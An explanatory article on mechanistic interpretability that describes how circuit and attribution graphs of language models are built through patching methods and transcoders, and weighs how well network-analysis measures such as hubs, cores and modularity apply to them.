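# Attribution graphs and causal circuit graphs as inputs to network analysis

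## What is a circuit graph, and what does network analysis ask of it?

A circuit graph is a directed graph of a neural network's internal parts. Each edge represents an estimate of how strongly one part influenced another in producing a chosen output. The graphs come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs, and most describe language models. Researchers usually read them by eye. They follow a few strong paths from the prompt to the answer, guess at a mechanism, and then intervene on the model to test the guess.

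Some researchers now treat the same graphs as data for network analysis, which measures properties of a whole graph, such as whether it has a few unusually central nodes, a dense core, or separate modules. Neuroscientists have measured these properties in brain wiring for years, but it is much less clear that the results mean the same thing for a circuit graph.

### A transformer as a graph

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called its embedding. Each token position then has its own running list, the residual stream, which passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the original embedding and whatever the earlier layers have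 added, and it does no processing itself.

Attention heads and MLP blocks each take a linear projection of the residual stream as input and add their result back to the stream. An attention head moves information from one token position to another, and each layer has several heads in parallel. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network) then transforms the stream at each position separately. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which the model uses to predict the next token.

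Each component adds its output to the stream, so an MLP block in layer 20 can pick up what a head in layer 3 added without any part in between being involved. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) sets out the standard construction, in which heads and MLP blocks are the nodes and an edge joins two nodes whenever the output of one can contribute to the input of the other. All edges run forwards, so the graph has no loops. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 234 such nodes, and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B has 1,188. Splitting every MLP block into its neurons raises the count to between 229,376 and 350,208, depending on the model.

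This full graph is not much use for network analysis. Nearly every node connects to every later node, so a node's number of connections indicates little except its depth. Early nodes have the most outgoing edges and late nodes the most incoming ones, even in a model with random weights. Any useful information has to come from the strength of the edges or from the choice of which edges to drop.

### Three things called a circuit

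The word "circuit" comes from work on vision models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to a 2020 research programme that framed networks as compositions of interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define it formally. If the network is a graph $G = (V, E)$, a circuit is a subgraph $C = (V_C, E_C)$, with $V_C \subseteq V$ and $E_C \subseteq E$, that carries out a coherent computation. This definition doesn't specify what the nodes are or how to choose them, and in practice people use the word for three different kinds of object.

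A *task circuit* is a set of heads and MLP blocks that accounts for a model's performance on a whole task. The best-known one covers indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The task is to finish sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 heads, sorted into seven roles. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this circuit as a benchmark.

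To test a task circuit, researchers collect a dataset of examples, disable everything outside the circuit, and check whether the behaviour survives. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that this workflow assumes, without saying so, that one task has one mechanism. If a model solved half the examples one way and half another, a procedure that returns a single circuit could not reveal it. Different ways of disabling the rest of the model and evaluating the result can also yield different circuits from the same model and task, so *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) treats "circuit" as an operational term, relative to a stated intervention and evaluation procedure.

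A *per-prompt feature graph* describes one prompt and one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the version at the centre of the current work, the attribution graph. Most of its nodes are features: learned directions in the model's activations, each active on few inputs and often matching a recognisable concept. The other nodes are token embeddings, output logits, and error terms for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has weight

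$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source was on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the link between the two in a more interpretable stand-in for the model.

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Their simplified graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter, then through a "say DAG" feature to the output. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that this word mainly affects which tokens the attention heads attend to, which the method doesn't explain.

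Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, and tens of thousands often remain after pruning. Each graph covers a single run of the model. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors therefore describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

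A *weight graph* is computed without a prompt. Elhage and colleagues showed that, because the residual stream is linear, multiplying the output weights of one part by the input weights of a later part gives a "virtual weight" between them. Doing this for every pair gives one fixed graph for the model. In an attribution graph, $w_{s \to t}$ in the formula above also depends on the attention patterns for that prompt, so removing the activations does not quite give the weight graph.

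A weight graph measures capacity. Li and colleagues, who build one over attention heads, state that a strong connection does not establish that the model uses that pathway for a given input. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives the example of a feature in layer 20 that responds to variants of the word "all". One of its links, from a feature in the first layer, appears in both the weight graph and the graph for the prompt "The team completed all". But the tokens with the strongest weight connections to the layer-20 feature are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates it.

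### The vocabulary of network analysis

A six-node example can illustrate most of the terms. Nodes *a* and *b* both point to *c*. Node *c* points to *d* and *e*, which both point to *f*. This is a *directed graph* because its edges are arrows. It is also *weighted* if each arrow has a number, such as 0.9 on the arrow from *a* to *c* and 0.1 on the arrow from *b* to *c*. A node's *in-degree* is the number of arrows arriving at it, and its *out-degree* is the number leaving it, so *c* has an in-degree of 2 and an out-degree of 2. A *path* is a route that follows the arrows, such as *a* to *c* to *d* to *f*.

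A *hub* is a node with unusually many connections, or one that lies on unusually many short paths. Node *c* is a hub in both senses. *Betweenness* measures the second property. It is the sum, over all pairs of other nodes, of the fraction of shortest paths between them that pass through the node. Node *c* scores 6 because every path from *a* and *b* to the three later nodes goes through it. Nodes *d* and *e* score 1.5 each.

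*PageRank*, which Google's founders devised for web pages, scores a node by how often a random walker lands on it when following the arrows and occasionally jumping to a random node. Here *f* ranks first and *c* second. Node *f* ranks first only because every path in the drawing ends there, and the output node can rank high for the same reason in graphs that researchers build backwards from an output.

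A *k-core* is the largest subgraph in which every node has at least *k* neighbours inside the subgraph. If we ignore the direction of the arrows, *a* and *b* have one neighbour each, so they drop out, and the remaining four nodes form the 2-core.

If we make a second copy of the drawing and join the two *c* nodes with one edge, the combined graph has 13 edges. *Modularity* is the share of edges that fall inside proposed groups minus the share expected by chance, given each node's degree. If each copy is a group, 12 of the 13 edges fall inside groups, compared with half expected by chance, so the modularity is about 0.42. A *rich club* is a set of high-degree nodes that connect to each other more than expected from their degrees alone. The two *c* nodes are candidates, though nodes with this many edges would often be connected by chance.

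A *small-world* graph has tight local clusters and short paths across the whole graph. The standard example is a ring of people who each know their nearest neighbours, with a few who also know someone far around the ring. The six-node drawing is not a small-world graph because it contains no triangles and so has no clustering.

Several of these definitions rely on "more than chance", which a *null model* makes precise. A null model is a set of randomised graphs that keep chosen properties of the real one. The result can depend on which properties they keep. In *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*, Shanahan, Bingman and colleagues (2013) compiled a wiring graph of the pigeon forebrain with 52 regions and 344 connections. They computed a small-world index, which is the graph's clustering relative to random graphs divided by its path length relative to random graphs. The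 index was 1.04, which they judged insignificant, when the random graphs had the same number of nodes and edges. It was 1.40, between the published values for cat and macaque cortex, when the random graphs also preserved every node's in-degree and out-degree.

Rewiring a transformer's graph can also create loops, which a forward-only graph cannot contain. In the six-node drawing, replacing the arrows *a* to *c* and *d* to *f* with *a* to *f* and *d* to *c* keeps every degree the same but makes *c* and *d* form a loop.

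### The connective core

Much of the interest in hubs and cores goes back to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness in which specialist brain processes compete for a shared channel and the winner broadcasts its content to all the others. In *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (2012), Shanahan proposed that a "connective core" could provide the wiring for this. The core is a small set of hubs that are central to the whole network and richly connected to each other. Information flows into the core and back out, so the core can broadcast, couple distant processes, and host the competition between them.

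The pigeon graph fits the proposal, with five such hubs, including a prefrontal-like region and part of the hippocampal formation. Shanahan and colleagues warn against equating a connective core with a *k*-core. Their data support this warning, since the innermost *k*-core included about half of all the regions. *Revisiting the global workspace orchestrating the hierarchical organization of the human brain*, by Deco, Vidaurre and Kringelbach, instead looks for a "functional rich club" of regions common to seven tasks and rest.

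In *Brain Dynamics and Connectivity*, Shanahan treats both wiring and neural dynamics as essential to workspace theory, so a dense core would not by itself establish a workspace in a brain, let alone in a language model. Li and colleagues apply network neuroscience methods to attention heads without making any biological claim.

### Where the fit is poor

These measures suit the pigeon graph. All 52 nodes are brain regions, and the graph is the same whatever the bird is doing. The team drew on more than four decades of tracing studies, and each region had been the target of at least one, so a missing edge is some evidence of a missing pathway.

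Circuit graphs differ from this in almost every respect. They include only part of the model, and the researcher largely decides how much. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026), this choice is explicit: the researcher sets a size *s*, and the method estimates a subgraph of that size that approximates the full model's output. In a pruned graph, a missing edge may only mean that the influence fell below a cut-off, so a node's degree counts only the edges left after pruning. The nodes also differ in kind. In an attribution graph, embeddings and error terms have only outgoing edges and logits have only incoming ones, so comparing their degrees with a feature's makes little sense.

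A circuit graph keeps only what mattered for one target output. A feature that fed dozens of other processes would look minor or vanish from the graph if none of those processes affected the chosen token. This is a problem for anyone looking for a connective core, because such a core is supposed to broadcast widely.

Finally, the graph changes with the prompt, and how much it changes depends on what the nodes represent. Li and Subramani extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, keeping the top 10% of nodes each time. They then measured how much of a typical example's circuit consisted of nodes that recurred in at least half the examples. The median was 88.6% when the nodes were attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons.

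The high figure is less reassuring than it looks because much the same components turn up for every task. Disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than disabling another task's circuit. Those figures come from one method of estimating importance. A second method gave 78.4% recurrence and a gap of 5.4 points. The two methods also selected largely different components. On a scale where 1 means identical sets, their circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

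## How do patching methods turn a model into a graph?

Most task circuits come from patching. A researcher alters one part of the model's computation, measures how much the output changes, and keeps that connection as an edge in the graph if the change is large enough. Patching can use attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes, so it doesn't require training a more interpretable replacement model first. But every edge depends on what the researcher altered and how.

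### Activation patching

Activation patching needs a pair of prompts and a number that measures the behaviour. For indirect object identification, the clean prompt is the unfinished sentence about Mary and John at the shop. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) make the corrupted prompt by changing the giver's name from "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely as the answer. Their metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In GPT-2 Small, it averages 3.80 on clean prompts and 0.03 on corrupted ones.

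The procedure takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. Let the rest of the model compute as usual, and read off the metric.

If the metric falls from 3.8 to 2.8 in the third run, that component was carrying information that accounted for about one point of the metric. Researchers also patch in the other direction, putting a clean activation into a corrupted run. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains that this tests whether the component is sufficient, while putting a corrupted activation into a clean run tests whether it is necessary.

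Patching a single edge works similarly. The input to a node $v$ is the sum of the outputs of all earlier nodes, so a researcher can corrupt one term of that sum and leave the others alone. Hanna and colleagues write the input to $v$ as

$$\sum_{u} \big[\, i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \,\big],$$

where $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if it isn't. The same formula serves to test a finished circuit, with every edge outside it corrupted. The share of the behaviour that remains is the circuit's faithfulness.

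Researchers disagree about what should replace the original activation. Some use zeros or an average over many prompts. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer activations from another prompt, following an argument that zeros and averages put the model in states it would never reach in practice. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, object that a patched activation still carries much of the original information. They report that well-known circuits drop to near-random performance when everything outside them is deleted.

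Both points seem partly right. The two prompts in a pair share nearly all their words, so the "corrupted" part of the model still supplies most of the sentence's content. A patching circuit therefore shows which parts of the model carry the *difference* between two prompts, and it can leave out parts that the model uses for both.

### ACDC: testing edges one at a time

Early researchers did all this by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated the search in 2023 with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it goes through the incoming edges one by one:

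1. Replace the activation on this edge with its corrupted value.
2. Run the model and compute the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the intact model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when they are identical.
3. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.

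If $\tau$ is 0.01 and the divergence so far is 0.050, ACDC removes an edge whose removal raises the divergence to 0.052 but keeps one whose removal would raise it to 0.090. On a task where GPT-2 Small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand.

Each decision depends on the ones before it. If two heads do the same job, ACDC can delete the first one it tests, because the second still does the job, and then has to keep the second. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order of testing changed the result. A head's absence from the graph therefore doesn't show that the head did nothing.

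ACDC is also slow because it runs the model separately for every edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that extracting its 75 circuits from models of at most 1.4 billion parameters took roughly 736 GPU-hours.

### Edge attribution patching

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the individual tests with an estimate for all edges at once. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), uses the gradient of the metric, which gives the rate at which the metric would change if each number inside the model changed slightly. The score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is

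$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v M,$$

the change in the source's output between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the metric $M$ at the target's input. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives every gradient. Two forward passes and one backward pass therefore cover the whole graph, however many edges it has.

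Suppose a head's output is a vector of two numbers, (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 2) on the corrupted one. The change is (−1.5, 1). If the gradient at the input of an MLP block is (0.8, −0.4), the edge from the head to that block scores −1.5 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.4) = −1.6, so EAP predicts that patching the edge would lower the metric by 1.6. If the gradient at the input of another block is (0.1, 0.3), the head's edge to that block scores +0.15, so patching it should raise the metric slightly.

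Two properties of this formula matter for network measures. First, the gradient at $v$ includes every route from $v$ to the output, so the score estimates an effect on the final answer, not how strongly $u$ affects $v$. Second, all edges leaving $u$ share the same change vector, and all edges entering $v$ share the same gradient. A head whose output differs a lot between the two prompts will therefore tend to have large scores on many outgoing edges, which can make it look like a hub.

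Syed and colleagues compared EAP's estimates with real patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation, and the fit was weak ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP still recovered circuits that researchers had found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, because picking out a circuit only requires the important edges to rank near the top.

### When the gradient is zero

EAP fails completely with KL divergence as the metric. It takes the gradient on the clean run, where the model's predictions match the intact model's. The divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. ACDC can use KL divergence because it actually makes each change and measures the result.

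Other metrics can be flat in places too. Suppose a metric equals an activation $z$ up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger $z$. If $z$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, patching lowers the metric by 1. But the gradient at $z = 3$ is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues respond with EAP-IG, where IG stands for integrated gradients. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend, and average the gradients:

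$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ is usually 5, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. If $z$ moves evenly along the path in the toy example, its values at the five blends are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the rest, so it averages 0.2 and the score is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. The edge now gets a nonzero score, although the correct value is −1.

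On a subject-verb agreement task, EAP scored the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block too low, and its circuits were useless until they had about 1,000 edges. EAP-IG ranked that edge highly and avoided the problem. Its ranking of the top 50 or so edges agreed better with real patching than EAP's did, but its estimates of effect size were not consistently more accurate over the whole graph.

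Later variants change the path or the weighting. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out that much of a straight line between two prompts can lie in regions where the gradient is close to zero. In the example they plot, these regions covered the first and last fifths of the line. Their method chooses each step by gradient descent, moving in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its corrupted value. With 97.5% of edges removed, its circuit recovered 80.1% of GPT-2 Small's behaviour on the Mary-and-John task, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. The method took 233 seconds, compared with 50 for EAP-IG and 13 for EAP.

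In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) keep the straight-line path but fix a different flaw. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the activation's total change, even if all of that change happens in one short stretch of the path. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change at that step and sums the results. They prove that when branches simply add together, CEAP ranks them by their true patching effects, and that EAP-IG can rank them incorrectly. CEAP scores also behave like a flow, in that the scores on any set of edges that fully separates the input from the output sum to the total change in the metric.

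EAP-IG is still the usual choice. Wu and colleagues treat it as the state of the art to beat, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that a version of it has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) uses EAP-IG for its main results and EAP-GP only in a pilot. Researchers still use ACDC when they care more about finding the exact edges than about saving compute. Yu and colleagues train a mask that switches each edge on or off instead of scoring edges.

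### From scores to a graph

EAP and its variants give every edge a score, and a separate rule determines which edges stay. The simplest rule keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. A rule that kept only helpful edges would leave out components that lower performance, such as several heads in GPT-2 Small on the Mary-and-John task.

Top-$k$ selection keeps the $k$ highest-scoring edges, whether or not they form a path from input to output. Suppose a graph has two routes from input to output, with edge scores in parentheses. The first goes from input to A (0.5), A to B (0.9) and B to output (0.3). The second goes from input to C (0.4) and C to output (0.35). The top three edges are A to B, input to A and input to C, and none of them reaches the output.

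Hanna and colleagues use a greedy search instead. It starts at the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. In the example, it first adds the edge from C to the output, then the edge from the input to C, then the edge from B to the output. Every node it adds has a path to the output, but B still has no incoming edge. A search that started at the input could leave nodes with no outgoing edge.

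Whichever rule they use, researchers then delete any node, other than the input and output, that has no parents or no children, and repeat until no such nodes remain. A node without parents gets only corrupted input, so it adds nothing. In the example, this step deletes the entire top-three selection and reduces the greedy selection to the route through C. In experiments on subject-verb agreement, it removed every edge from EAP circuits of 100 and 200 edges and reduced one of 1,000 edges to 807.

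After this clean-up, every node lies on a path from input to output. This guarantees that the graph is connected and that every node between the two ends has at least two edges, so neither property is evidence about the model. A randomised graph needs the same clean-up before the two can be compared fairly.

ACDC removes dead ends as it runs. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, removing its incoming edges has no effect on the output, so they fall below the threshold too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* chose ACDC partly for this reason. On a task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt, EAP-IG circuits of matching size recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of the larger models tested, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. The paper's explanation is that EAP-IG ranks edges independently, so the edges it selects can be disconnected. This is only one task, though, and EAP-IG does much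 better elsewhere.

### One graph per task

Researchers normally average the scores over all of a task's prompts before selecting edges. Elimadi averages over 200 prompts, while Hanna and colleagues use between 190 and 2,000, depending on the task. The resulting graph describes the task as a whole, and there may be no single prompt on which the model uses all of it.

EAP's formula also works on a single pair of prompts, one clean and one corrupted. It gives every edge a score for that pair, and the same selection rules turn these scores into a single-prompt graph. The nodes are the same heads and MLP blocks for every prompt, so graphs from different prompts are easy to align.

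Wu and colleagues built single-prompt graphs for 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The prompts followed several sentence templates, and the graphs fell into two clear groups by template. Graphs within a group overlapped substantially, while graphs from different groups shared almost no edges. In a task-level graph that merged the two groups, a node could look central without being central for any prompt.

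It is hard to decide how large a single-prompt graph should be. Computing faithfulness means dividing by the difference between the clean and corrupted results, which is close to zero on some prompts. On those prompts, the score can change sharply as edges are added, even when the circuit's output stays fairly close to the model's.

### What the nodes and edges mean for a network analyst

The nodes are few and coarse. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, so its graph has 158 nodes, including the input and output. Methods usually keep or remove each edge for all token positions at once. A head that does one thing at "Mary" and another at the last word is therefore a single node, and its degree counts the edges used for both.

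The candidate graph connects 11,611 of the 12,403 possible forward pairs of nodes, leaving out only pairs of heads in the same layer. The usual count of 32,491 edges is higher because it treats each head's query, key and value inputs separately. The query and key inputs determine which positions the head attends to, and the value input determines what it copies. Pythia-160m has the same numbers of layers and heads, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* counts only 11,467 edges for it, which fits one edge per pair. A head's in-degree can therefore be up to three times as high when its inputs are counted separately. Analysts need to either merge the parallel edges or report that they kept them separate.

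Scores can be negative, and many standard network measures assume positive weights. Taking absolute values makes those measures usable, but a head that opposes the answer can then rank as a hub alongside the heads that produce it.

The scores also depend on the corrupted prompt. If a component has the same output on both prompts, $z'_u - z_u$ is zero, so all its outgoing edges score zero. For example, a head that signals that a name should come next might have the same output on the "John" and "Sally" versions. The graph would then show no outgoing edges from that head, even if the answer depended on it and many later components used its output.

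A good faithfulness score isn't always evidence for a circuit's individual edges. Many studies test a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of every selected node, including those the method rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that this raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that keeps only the selected edges. The looser test may be enough for a claim about which nodes matter, but degrees and cores need the stricter test because they depend on the edges.

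### How stable are these graphs?

An edge's patching effect varies from prompt to prompt. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 Small on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but many edges have scores close to the cut-off, so a small shift in the average moves them in or out of the graph.

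The usual measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges.

| What changed | Method and model | Mean edge overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled with replacement | EAP-IG, three models and three tasks (Méloux and colleagues) | 0.561 |
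| New prompts from the same generator | EAP-IG, same models (Méloux and colleagues) | 0.790 |
| Prompts paraphrased | EAP-IG, same models, two of the tasks (Méloux and colleagues) | 0.799 |
| New prompts of the same kind | ACDC, Pythia-70m (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*) | 0.795 |
| New prompts of the same kind | ACDC, Pythia-1.4b (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*) | 0.385 |

In both studies, circuits look less stable in larger models. Chance doesn't explain the gap between the smallest and largest Pythia models. Random edge sets as dense as these circuits would overlap by about 0.18 in the smallest model and 0.01 in the largest. Wu and colleagues found that CEAP circuits are at least as consistent as EAP-IG circuits when the prompts change, so some of the instability comes from the scoring method and can be fixed.

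The high figure for paraphrasing is not directly comparable with the near-zero overlap that Wu and colleagues found between template groups. Méloux and colleagues compare circuits averaged over whole datasets, and averaging may hide differences that are clear between single prompts.

Changing the corruption can change the circuit a lot or hardly at all. In the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, Méloux and colleagues replaced activations from corrupted prompts with average activations. The overlap between the original and new circuits was 0.96 for subject-verb agreement and 0.57 for the later-year task. The later-year circuits have 16 and 28 edges, so an overlap of 0.57 means that the larger contains all of the smaller. Also changing the rule for combining scores from a sum to a median cut the overlap to 0.09. When they corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the embeddings, the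 circuit also changed with the amount of noise.

On the Mary-and-John task, the Llama circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour this poorly can be expected to disagree with one another too. Conmy and colleagues found a cleaner case in two tiny models compiled from known programs. ACDC did badly on both when it patched with activations from corrupted prompts, but recovered the exact circuit at any threshold when it patched with zeros.

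Circuits with different edges can implement the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted separate circuits for rare and common words on the copying task, then ran each circuit on the other words. Edges that appeared in only one group's circuit helped almost equally on all the groups. Only 1–2% of those edges appeared every time the extraction was repeated, compared with 57–82% of the edges common to all groups. This is probably due to redundancy, because when several routes can perform the same function, small differences in the data determine which one remains after pruning.

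It is less clear whether the template groups found by Wu and colleagues are also interchangeable. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. Overlap alone can't show whether the groups are interchangeable. Running each group's circuit on the other group's prompts would test this more directly.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should reach an average overlap of 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets to count as stable. They add that their measure counts all edges equally, so core edges could stay the same while peripheral ones change. An analyst who wants to report a hub could recompute its rank in each resampled circuit, which takes little computation once the circuits exist.

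## How is an attribution graph built from a replacement model?

A patching graph can show that an MLP block matters to an answer, but it represents the block as a single node, however many different things the block does. MLP blocks are hard to split up because they are nonlinear, so the effect of one part of the input depends on the rest. Attribution graphs avoid this problem by replacing each MLP block with a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the block using sparsely active features, and then holding the model's other nonlinear steps fixed for one prompt. The connections between features are then linear, so a single number can describe the direct effect of one feature on another. The method doesn't need a corrupted prompt.

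### Transcoders

A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP block, and researchers train it to produce the same output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, turned this idea into a method for tracing circuits in 2024. Their transcoder computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

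where $x$ is the block's input, $\hat{y}$ is the imitation of its output, and $z$ lists the activation of every feature. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

Training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

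The first term penalises inaccurate imitation, and the second penalises total activation, which pushes most features to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a less accurate imitation. The number of nodes in the graph therefore depends partly on $\lambda$, which is a training setting.

Earlier feature graphs used sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the model's activations at one point instead of imitating a computation. Autoencoder features on opposite sides of an MLP block still interact through the block, so the strength of their connection changes with the input. Transcoder features replace the block, which removes this problem. They also seem about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. When Dunefsky and colleagues rated 50 random features of each kind without knowing which was which, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder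 features.

These are per-layer transcoders, because each one writes only to the output of its own MLP block. Ameisen and colleagues instead use cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones, with a separate decoder vector for each. The imitation of layer $\ell$ then sums contributions from all features up to that layer:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'},$$

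where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $\ell'$.

The choice between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders changes the shape of the graph. Models often strengthen the same piece of information layer after layer. A per-layer transcoder represents this as a chain of near-identical features, while a cross-layer transcoder can use one feature for the whole chain. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length seven with only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduces to features in the first layer. For a capital-city analogy, the average path length was 3.7 with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with a cross-layer one. Short paths in a cross-layer graph may therefore result from the choice of transcoder.

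Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but they can misrepresent the model. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other in turn over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph omits part of the mechanism.

Cross-layer transcoders also take more computing power to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one on a single H100 chip would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and about 3,844 hours for Gemma 2 9B with 5 million features. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) describes an open library and reports using it to train one for the smallest Llama 3.2 model in 17 hours on eight H100s. Per-layer transcoders are still a common choice for larger open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen,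 2026) uses them on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### The replacement model and its local version

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP block swapped for its transcoder. It runs like the original, with ordinary attention, but each layer's errors change the next layer's input, so they build up. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model. The largest had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and the replacement model built from it matched the original's top prediction on half of the test prompts. They tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

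This is too unreliable for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and store its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and the output of every MLP block.
2. Compute which features are active at each layer and token position, and what output they give.
3. Wherever this output differs from the MLP block's real output, add the difference back as a fixed error term.
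4. Keep the attention patterns and denominators at their stored values from then on.

An attention pattern is the set of weights a head uses to combine information from different token positions. A normalisation denominator is the measure of the residual stream's size by which a transformer divides the stream before passing it to a block. The pattern and the denominator normally depend on the input. When both are held fixed, attention becomes a weighted sum and normalisation becomes division by a constant. The only remaining nonlinearity is in the features, which activate only when their total input is above a threshold.

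The local replacement model has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on this prompt. This match is not evidence of a good transcoder, because the error terms would make up the whole difference even if the transcoder were untrained. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. The two models could reach the same answer through different mechanisms, and researchers can detect this only by changing something inside both models.

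### From weights to edges

The edge formula, $A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$, multiplies the source node's activation by the virtual weight between the source and the target. In the simplest case, two per-layer features at the same token position interact directly through the residual stream, and the virtual weight is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. If the decoder vector is (1, 2) and the encoder vector is (0.3, 0.1), the virtual weight is 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.5. A source with an activation of 4 therefore contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the target.

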